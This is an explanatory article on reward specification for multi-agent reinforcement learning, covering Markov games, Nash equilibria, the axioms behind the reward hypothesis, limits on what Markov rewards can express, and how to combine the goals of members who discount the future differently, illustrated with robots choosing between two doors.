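# Reward specification for multi-agent systems: what carries over from one agent to many

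## What has to be specified when one agent becomes many?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) uses the term "reward specification" for providing an agent with such a function. The designer has to turn a mission, meaning whatever they want achieved, into numbers. This is attractive because the designer only needs to be able to rate outcomes, not know how to bring the good ones about. Roy explains that it is also risky, because a designer writes the function with certain situations in mind, and an agent that explores a large environment will end up in others, where the same function can work against the designer's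 aims.

With several agents, a reward can also describe correctly what each agent should do but leave out how their actions have to fit together. Suppose a robot must get past a wall with two doors, left and right. Either door will do, so the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 whichever it chooses. Suppose a second robot is then added with the same task and a copy of the same reward, and each door admits only one robot at a time. The robots can both head for the left door, collide, and score 1 each, because each is rewarded for choosing a door whether or not it gets through. The reward worked for a lone robot because it would get through whichever door it chose. A reward that captures the group's task is 1 if the robots choose different doors and 0 if they choose the same one.

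| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Solo reward, copied to each robot | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| left | right | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| right | left | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| right | right | 1 and 1 | 0 |

### One agent: the Markov decision process

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$:

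$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

At time $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. It receives reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. The reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

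$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

A policy of this form is stationary, because the rule stays the same over time. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one action. The return is the total reward along one run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Roy gives the rule of thumb that an agent looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means a horizon of about 100. The value of a policy in a state is the return it earns on average from there:

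$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent walks along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the last cell and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From the middle cell, the value $v$ of walking towards the end satisfies $v = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times v$, which gives $v \approx 0.976$. One cell further back, the value falls to about 0.857 because the agent needs an extra step to reach the reward.

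An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, states the classical result that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. Randomising cannot help a lone agent, because the expected return of a random choice is an average of its actions' expected returns, which cannot exceed the largest of those returns. All optimal policies also have the same value in every state, because none can beat another from any state.

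These facts simplify reward design for a single agent. The robot alone at the wall has two optimal policies, going left and going right. Both earn the same return, so the designer doesn't need to specify which one it should learn.

### Several agents: the Markov game

With $n$ agents the model becomes a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game:

$$(N, S, A_1, \dots, A_n, P, R_1, \dots, R_n, \gamma)$$

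Here $N$ is the set of agents. Each agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and its own reward function $R_i$. All agents see the state and choose at the same moment, and their choices together form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and every reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ depend on the joint action. The agents' policies taken together form a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, and each agent has its own value under it:

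$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

The single agent's value function becomes $n$ value functions, one per agent, and each depends on every agent's policy. A robot's score can collapse without any change in its own behaviour because another robot has started using the door it uses.

The model is older than the MDP it seems to extend. Shapley (1953) introduced it in *Stochastic Games* for two players with exactly opposed interests, and MDPs followed in 1957. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, play in Shapley's version had some chance of ending at every step, whatever the players did. This has the same effect as a discount factor, since $\gamma$ can equally be read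 as the probability that the game continues. Littman (2019), in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, recalls thinking of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs and learning only later that, historically, MDPs are the restricted case.

Littman's 1994 paper brought the model into reinforcement learning. The MDP framework could represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman treated only two opponents, and wrote that this left out cooperation. For the cooperative case, Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) described multiagent MDPs, in which all the agents share one utility function. The example of the two robots with the group reward is a multiagent MDP with a single decision.

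### Best response and Nash equilibrium

In a group, asking for agent $i$'s best policy makes no sense until somebody says what the others will do. Suppose the others' policies stay fixed. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. Agent $i$ can then average over what they might do:

$$R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

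The same averaging gives transition probabilities that depend on $a_i$ alone. What is left, as Garrido-Merchán sets out, is an ordinary MDP for agent $i$, with all the single-agent guarantees intact. An optimal policy of that MDP is a best response to the others:

$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy $\pi^*$ in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone:

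$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*,\, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i, \text{ policy } \pi_i \text{ and state } s$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. With one agent, this condition is just optimality. Nash equilibrium is therefore a natural generalization of the optimal policy, and some properties carry over, including the existence of a stationary solution. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to Shapley, who proved that a stationary equilibrium exists for two opposed players, and Fink, who extended the proof to any number of players with any rewards.

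When one agent becomes many, a deterministic policy may no longer be optimal. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who knows a deterministic policy can beat it every time. Littman showed how much this matters in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained each player for a million steps, then froze it and trained a new challenger to beat it. Two players trained with Q-learning, a single-agent method that looks for a deterministic policy, won none of their games against their challengers (about 5,500 games for one and 1,200 for the other). Two others trained with minimax-Q, Littman's variant that can learn to randomise, won 35.0% and 37.5%. An optimal player would have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged.

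All solutions to a single-agent problem have the same value, but this doesn't carry over to many agents either, as the two doors show. If robot 2 takes the left door with probability $q$, then under the group reward robot 1 expects $1 - q$ from the left door and $q$ from the right. The joint actions (left, right) and (right, left) are both Nash equilibria worth 1, since a robot that switched alone would cause a collision. In a third equilibrium, both robots toss a fair coin. Each then expects ½ whichever door it takes, and the pair collides half the time. A designer who knows only that the robots have reached an equilibrium therefore can't tell whether they will get through the doors. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, identify this as a general obstacle, because different Nash policies may give an agent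 different values, so a group has no single value to aim at.

The copied solo reward is worse because it gives each robot 1 under every joint policy. It therefore doesn't rank the joint policies, and all of them are Nash equilibria, including the one in which both robots always go left.

The robots may also never reach an equilibrium. Suppose both start with the left door under the group reward, and each then switches to its best response. Each correctly works out that the right door would earn 1 if the other robot stayed put, so both switch and collide on the right. By the same reasoning, both then switch back to the left, and this can continue forever. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the reduction to an MDP is exact when the other agents' policies are frozen, but that this assumption fails whenever all the agents are learning at once.

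### What the designer has to decide

A designer writes one reward function of state and action for a single agent, but with $n$ agents must first decide which reward each one receives. A shared reward gives every agent the same signal, so $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$. Individual rewards may differ between agents and can range from nearly identical to exactly opposed. The choice of rewards therefore also sets whether the agents are in a cooperative or competitive setting, a distinction that does not exist when $n = 1$.

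In the door example, the natural group reward is shared by both robots and has three equilibria of mixed quality. A designer could instead reward robot 1 only for going left and robot 2 only for going right. These individual rewards have a single, collision-free equilibrium, but they also fix which robot uses which door, when the mission required only that the robots use different doors. If robot 1 starts beside the right-hand door, it has to cross the room unnecessarily to get its reward. Individual rewards can also be derived from the group's reward. The difference reward, for example, subtracts what the group would have received had that agent taken a default action.

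Then there is what the reward may depend on. It would be convenient to score each robot on its own action only, as in the single-agent case. For the doors this cannot work in full, however cleverly the designer picks the numbers. Suppose robot 1 earns $r_1(a_1)$, robot 2 earns $r_2(a_2)$, and the total is supposed to be higher for both of the good outcomes than for either collision. Add up the totals of the two good outcomes:

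$$[r_1(\text{left}) + r_2(\text{right})] + [r_1(\text{right}) + r_2(\text{left})]$$

The scores of the two collisions add up to the same four terms as those of the two good outcomes, so the good outcomes cannot both score above both collisions. Rewards that depend only on each robot's own action can favour one assignment of doors, as in the example with fixed roles, but they cannot express a preference for different doors regardless of which robot takes which. That preference requires a reward that depends on the joint action, and somebody or something has to observe both robots to compute it.

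The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions in every state, or about 9.8 million, and giving each robot its own reward would take ten numbers for each joint action. That is too many to enter by hand, so in practice a designer would write a rule, such as a penalty for each pair of robots at the same door, which for ten robots means checking 45 pairs. The rule is short, but it has to cover combinations the designer has never pictured, and there are far more of these than with one robot.

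Finally, the designer decides what each agent observes. Observations can limit how well the agents do, even though they are not part of the reward function. Suppose both robots run the same program and see the same thing. If the program is deterministic, they always choose the same door and score 0. If each robot independently goes left with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most ½. Changing the reward would not help, because the group reward already matches the mission exactly.

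If each robot can read its own number, both can run the same deterministic program and still take different doors, robot 1 the left and robot 2 the right. This rule is a convention, or social law, one of the coordination mechanisms that Boutilier discusses alongside learning. If robot 2 can see robot 1's choice before moving, it can take the other door without a convention. A Markov game assumes that every agent sees the full state, but not the choices the others are making at that moment. Often each robot sees only its own surroundings. If the robots also share a reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), in which a robot choosing a door may not know what the other has seen.

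## Can every team mission be written as a reward?

The group reward for the two doors is a table of four numbers, and it fits the mission exactly. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that we can treat any goal or purpose of a single agent as maximising one expected total of rewards. This is called the reward hypothesis, and later work has shown that it holds for some missions and fails for others. A team runs into the same failures as a single agent, and into further ones because several members act or several people have a say.

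### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what conditions a designer's preferences must meet for a reward to capture them. The designer starts by comparing histories, or lotteries over histories where chance plays a part, without assigning them numbers. A history is a finite sequence of observation-action pairs. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some length onwards, they always prefer the histories the first policy produces to those the second produces.

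Four of the axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. For the robots at the wall they amount to this:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if a quick passage beats a slow one, and a slow one beats a collision, then a quick passage beats a collision.
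- Independence: if a quick passage beats a slow one, it still does when each comes with the same 10% chance of a flat battery.
- Continuity: some gamble between a quick passage and a collision is exactly as good as a certain slow passage.

Continuity already excludes a designer who would accept no risk of collision, however small, in exchange for speed.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks all the lotteries. A reward follows at once. When step $x$ comes after history $h$, pay the agent the change in utility:

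$$r(x; h) = u(h \cdot x) - u(h)$$

These payments add up to the utility of the whole history (taking the empty history as zero), so under the four axioms some reward always exists. The trouble is that it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. They state it in terms of lotteries, but with utilities in hand it comes to this:

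$$u(x \cdot h) - u(x \cdot k) = \gamma(x)\,[\,u(h) - u(k)\,], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(x) \le 1$$

Here $h$ and $k$ are two possible continuations after the first step $x$. That step may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$, which may vary from step to step, satisfy $u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$. The paper comes with a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

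Even fairly simple missions can break the fifth axiom. Suppose a single robot passes the wall twice and has to use each door once, in either order. If it went left the first time, the designer wants it to go right the second time, so $u(\text{left} \cdot \text{right}) > u(\text{left} \cdot \text{left})$, and by the axiom $u(\text{right}) > u(\text{left})$. If it went right the first time, the same reasoning gives $u(\text{left}) > u(\text{right})$. These inequalities contradict each other, so no Markov reward can express the mission unless the robot can observe which door it used before. Observing which trip it is on is not enough.

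Completeness can be doubted for a different reason. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that involve no incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish indifference from having no preference, and mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether one can compare justice with mercy. Groups can easily lack a complete ranking. If the owners of two robots agree only that an outcome is better when it is better for both, they cannot jointly rank outcomes that help one and hurt the other.

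### Missions that no Markov reward expresses

The earlier *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines tasks in terms of behaviour. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a Markov reward for a learning agent, Bob. Alice can define the task in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, all of which must earn more than any other policy (and, in the stricter version, earn the same as each other). She can rank policies from best to worst, and may leave some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions.

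For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues proved that there are cases with no Markov reward. One counterexample serves for all three. There are two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. To see why this fails, suppose that Bob alternates between the states whatever he does, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The first state then receives $1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + \dots \approx 5.26$ discounted visits and the second receives about 4.74. A policy that takes action $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second is worth

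$$V(a, b) = 5.26\,R(s_1, a) + 4.74\,R(s_2, b)$$

The acceptable policies are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Their values sum to the same four terms as those of the unacceptable policies, (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help. A similar difficulty prevents a reward from expressing the more ordinary task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

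To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the counterexample isn't an isolated case, but they are a poor guide to how often a designer will meet the problem, because random sets of policies don't much resemble the missions people choose.

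Whether a mission can be written as a reward depends a lot on what the designer wants the reward to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if the task is a single stationary, deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes it optimal, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. (With several learners, the counterpart is to make a chosen joint policy an equilibrium, which puts a condition on every agent's reward.) They prefer to require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. They also describe missions that concern what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as always being able to return to the start, which typically have no Markov reward.

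Alice doesn't have to guess whether a reward exists. Abel and colleagues give a test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For a set of acceptable policies it goes like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits.
2. Do the same for its neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
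3. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts times the rewards, so any condition on values is linear in the unknown rewards. Use a linear program to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every neighbour a value lower by at least $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible.
4. If $\epsilon$ can be positive, the program has found a reward. If it can't, there is none.

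Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be improved, one state at a time, until it is optimal. If these improvements start outside the acceptable set and end inside it, they must pass through a neighbour. That neighbour is already worse than every acceptable policy, so the starting policy is too.

The test requires that rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when rewards must come from a finite set, so an efficient method for that version is unlikely to exist. Alice also has to know the environment, because a task may have a reward that works in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. For a team, the size of the input is the obstacle. The test takes time polynomial in the number of joint actions, but ten robots can have millions of joint actions in every state.

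### Several rewards with thresholds

A designer can express more with several rewards than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses a vector of rewards and sets a minimum for the value of each component. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum.

For the task with two states, Miura gives a reward of (1, −1) whenever the agent takes action 2 and (0, 0) otherwise, and requires scores of at least 2 and −8. The discounted visits add up to 10, so a policy that always takes action 2 scores (10, −10) and fails the second minimum, while one that never takes it scores (0, 0) and fails the first. If the agent alternates between the states, the two acceptable policies score about (5.26, −5.26) and (4.74, −4.74), and both meet the minimums.

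Miura proves that something similar works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, with at most one component for each unacceptable policy, provided the task does not separate two policies with identical visit counts. Each policy's visit counts can be treated as a point in space. One reward with one threshold makes a single flat cut through that space. In the task with two states, no flat cut can separate the good points from the bad ones, because the line joining the two good points crosses the line joining the two bad ones. Several cuts can separate them, because deterministic policies sit at the corners of the space of possible visit counts, so there is always a cut that removes one bad corner and leaves the good points alone.

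One component per unacceptable policy could still mean an enormous number of components, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another can also violate the independence and continuity axioms. Suppose a team should deliver as many parcels as it can while keeping the chance of a collision at or below 10%. Plan X delivers 5 parcels with a 10% chance of collision, and plan Y delivers 8 with a 20% chance, so the designer prefers X. Suppose each plan is then mixed half and half with a plan that delivers 5 with no chance of collision. The mixture with X delivers 5 on average. The mixture with Y delivers 6.5 on average with a 10% chance of collision, which is allowed, so the designer now prefers the mixture with Y. This reversal violates independence, though many people would find it sensible.

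### From one agent to a team

These results carry over to a team if we treat it as one agent whose action is the joint action. Garrido-Merchán notes that with a shared reward this is correct for a central planner, but doesn't address which optimal joint action independent agents would each pick. With the team treated as one agent, the group reward already expresses "use different doors". This holds even if neither robot sees the other's choice, because Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent.

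Suppose instead that the reward has to be a sum of separate scores, $r_1(a_1) + r_2(a_2)$. Adding up the four possible totals has already shown that this can't express the mission. Robot 2's score shows where it breaks down. If robot 1 goes left, the mission ranks right above left for robot 2:

$$r_1(\text{left}) + r_2(\text{right}) > r_1(\text{left}) + r_2(\text{left}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_2(\text{right}) > r_2(\text{left})$$

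If robot 1 goes right, the ranking for robot 2 is the other way round:

$$r_1(\text{right}) + r_2(\text{left}) > r_1(\text{right}) + r_2(\text{right}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_2(\text{left}) > r_2(\text{right})$$

Robot 1's score cancels in both lines, leaving two fixed numbers that would each have to be larger than the other. The example of the lone robot making two trips leads to the same contradiction, with its first trip in place of robot 1.

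Approximating the group reward with a sum of separate scores doesn't help. The closest such sum, by squared error over the four joint actions, is ½ for every joint action, so it carries no information about the mission. Separate scores can work only when each robot's better action doesn't depend on what the others do, as when each robot has its own corridor to sweep.

Miura's thresholds offer a way round this, but the guarantee covers only deterministic policies, and here that restriction matters. One component can count the robots at the left door, with a minimum of 1, and the other can be minus that count, with a minimum of −1. Each component is a sum of separate scores, and together the minimums require exactly one robot on the left, but only in expectation. A planner could toss one coin and send both robots left on heads and both right on tails. The expected count is then 1, so this policy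 meets both minimums even though the robots collide every time.

A Markov reward on joint actions can link what the robots do at one moment, but it can't link choices they make at different moments. Suppose the robots pass through two such walls in turn, carrying the two ends of a cable, and have to keep to the same sides so that the cable doesn't twist. The acceptable plans are "robot 1 left, robot 2 right" at both walls, or the reverse at both. For the central planner, each assignment of doors is one joint action, so this is Abel and colleagues' counterexample again, with "the same in both" in place of "different in each", and the same four terms cancel.

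Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state records who went left at the first wall, a Markov reward exists again. Reward machines add such a record systematically. They are finite automata that track progress through a mission and give reward on their transitions. Reward machines can't express every task either. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of writing an objective. They proved, for example, that reward machines, linear temporal logic (formulas about what must happen next, eventually or always) and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two can't. They suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are intractable to optimise in general. Convenience is a large part of why Markov rewards remain the default. They suit dynamic programming and so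 fit a wide range of existing algorithms, as Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

### Combining the goals of several members

Some missions combine the goals of several team members, or of several people the team serves. For example, a planner might run a fleet of robots for two owners, each with their own reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the planner's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the owners' rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes making the worse-off owner as well off as possible (maximin), using one owner's reward only to break ties in the other's, and bringing as many owners as possible above some minimum.

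A small case shows why maximin can't be written as a Markov reward. At every step the fleet serves owner A or owner B, and the owner it serves receives 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always serving A gives the owners 10 and 0, always serving B gives them 0 and 10, and tossing a fair coin at every step gives each of them 5 on average. The coin is best under maximin because the worse-off owner gets 5 instead of 0. Under a Markov reward that gives $a$ for serving A and $b$ for serving B, the three policies have values $10a$, $10b$ and $5a + 5b$. The last is the average of the other two, so it can't be larger than both.

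Whether this counts against Markov rewards depends partly on what one makes of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then the group's value must be a weighted sum of the members' values, plus a constant:

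$$V_{\text{group}} = c + \sum_i w_i V_i$$

The weights are the same in every state and for every policy. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so making them positive requires also assuming that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

On Harsanyi's view, then, a planner who favours maximin violates independence, an axiom of rational choice. The planner is indifferent between always serving A and always serving B, yet prefers a coin toss between those two policies to either one. But the toss seems fairer, which is a reason to doubt that independence should apply to a group.

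If the members share a discount factor, Harsanyi's weighted sum is easy to turn into a reward, because the weights can move inside the sum over time:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i\right]$$

The designer adds up the members' rewards with their weights and gives every agent the result as a shared reward.

### When members discount the future differently

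That rearrangement needs a common $\gamma$. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what goes wrong without one. In its example, there is only one state, and at each step an agent either works or plays. Play gives a reward of 0.5 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, because the pleasure of play lies mostly in the present. Work gives a reward of 0.3 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its values under the two objectives, as Harsanyi's theorem allows with weights of 1.

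| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Judged from today, playing tomorrow as well would add 0.25 from play but lose 0.27 from work, so the agent plans to work. The next day, though, the agent is in the same state and makes the same calculation as before. A day of play is again worth 0.5 and loses 0.3 from work, so the agent plays and puts off the work by another day. This repeats every day, so the agent plays for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

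No Markov reward produces the best plan, which is to play today and work tomorrow. The reward for play would have to be higher than the reward for work today and lower than it tomorrow, but the state is the same on both days, so the rewards must be the same too.

Pitis's impossibility theorem generalises this. It shows that when members' discount factors may differ, no rule for combining their preferences can meet Harsanyi's conditions and three others. The first is dynamic consistency, which requires the group's preferences today about tomorrow's choices to match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The second is that the rule must work for any individual preferences. The third is that every member must count, so no weight can be zero.

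The core of the proof is short. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between them in value for members 1 and 2, counted from tomorrow. The first day's rewards cancel, so today these differences are worth $\gamma_1 D_1$ and $\gamma_2 D_2$, and the group's difference is their weighted sum. If the group is itself dynamically consistent, it has a discount factor of its own, $\gamma_g$, and its difference today must also be $\gamma_g$ times its difference tomorrow:

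$$w_1 \gamma_1 D_1 + w_2 \gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma_g\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

If member 1 is indifferent between two plans and member 2 is not, then $D_1 = 0$, and the remaining terms give $\gamma_2 = \gamma_g$. Similarly, if only member 2 is indifferent, then $\gamma_1 = \gamma_g$. The two members must therefore have the same discount factor.

Pitis's way out is to let the weights change over time. After each step, multiply every objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divide by the group's:

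$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_g}$$

In the example, take $\gamma_g = 1$ for simplicity. After the first day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A second day of play would gain $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and lose $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, the same values the agent expected the day before, so it works. On the following day, the gain would be 0.125 and the loss 0.243, and the gain keeps shrinking relative to the loss. The reward now depends on the past, but the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history, because adding one number per objective to the state makes the reward Markov again.

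When each discount factor is constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, work directly with a planner who maximises the sum of several people's discounted payoffs, judged from the start. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it, which costs each of them $1 million in the year they do so and brings each $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these payoffs, in millions of dollars:

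| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice and Bob receive identical payments, but Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The best total, 14.11, comes from waiting exactly two years, which a planner without memory can't do. It could expand with probability ¼ each year, for a total of 13.67, which is better than expanding at once or never. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a planner able to count steps always has an optimal deterministic plan. It can compute that plan in polynomial time as long as the discount factors aren't too close together. Restricting the planner to memoryless policies doesn't make the problem easier, because deciding how well such policies can do is NP-hard.

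Several of the axioms behind Pitis's theorem are open to objection. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the members assign the same probabilities to events, and it fails if they don't. Decision theorists also dispute independence and dynamic consistency. Pitis acknowledges this but replies that the standard reinforcement learning model assumes even more.

The objection to dynamic consistency seems to me the most serious for a team that operates for a long time, because dynamic consistency holds the team to its first-day preferences on every later day.

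The repaired agent plays once and then works forever, even if it later comes to value play more. Pitis regards this as a strong case against letting dynamic consistency fix a policy over a long horizon, and proposes two compromises. One is to reset the extra numbers every $N$ steps, so that the agent in the example plays once every $N$ steps. The other, historical discounting, lets the influence of past weights fade. Pitis tried it on a variant in which the agent comes to value occasional play. When past weights faded by 2% a step, the agent played once, worked for 50 steps and then played every tenth step. By the first day's standards, this behaviour was worth 3.198, against a maximum of 3.200. When past weights had no influence, the agent's behaviour was worth 2.635.

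The axioms also don't determine the group's own discount factor. A designer could use the highest individual discount factor, or choose one so that the weights always add up to 1. Pitis treats this choice as a value judgment that doesn't follow from the mathematics, and warns against adopting a solution merely because it seems to work.

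## What guarantees remain when all agents share one reward?

When all agents share one reward, a single value ranks all their joint policies, so some joint policy is best for everyone. A group with conflicting individual rewards may have no such policy. How much more of the single-agent theory carries over depends on who chooses the actions and on what each agent can see.

### One controller, one large MDP

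Suppose a central controller sees the state and tells every robot what to do. Each of its decisions is a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, which earns the shared reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ and leads to a next state that depends only on $s$ and $\mathbf{a}$. The controller therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the team's joint actions. If $Q^*(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the return from taking $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, then

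$$Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^*(s', \mathbf{a}')$$

The controller picks a joint action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. All the single-agent guarantees apply. Garrido-Merchán states that the optimal value of this MDP is the best any joint policy can achieve, and that at least one optimal joint policy is stationary and deterministic.

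The drawback is that the maximisation is over joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Standard methods take time polynomial in the number of states times the number of joint actions, and twenty robots with five actions each already have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions.

The amount of computation falls if each robot affects only a few others. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, treat the team as a single MDP but approximate its value by a sum of terms that each involve only a small part of the problem. Suppose twenty robots stand in a line and $Q^*$ is a sum of terms, one for each pair of neighbours. The controller can start at one end and work out the first robot's best action for each action of the second, then the second's best for each action of the third, and so on. It checks 25 combinations for each of the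 19 links, or 475 in all, and the answer is exact. But this requires the value to split up along the line. It isn't enough for the reward to do so, because an action at one end may affect the other end several steps later.

### Choosing separately

If every robot sees the state, the team does not need the controller at run time. A deterministic joint policy splits into one policy per robot, and the team earns the same reward as it would with the controller, provided each robot follows its own part of the same joint policy.

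In the two-door example, robots that toss separate coins earn only ½ on average. A controller that tossed one coin to decide which robot goes left, and sent the other right, would earn 1 every time. Each robot goes left half the time under both schemes, so the difference in reward comes only from how their choices are correlated. Robots that can each compute the optimal joint actions could coordinate by following a shared convention, such as taking the first optimal joint action in alphabetical order.

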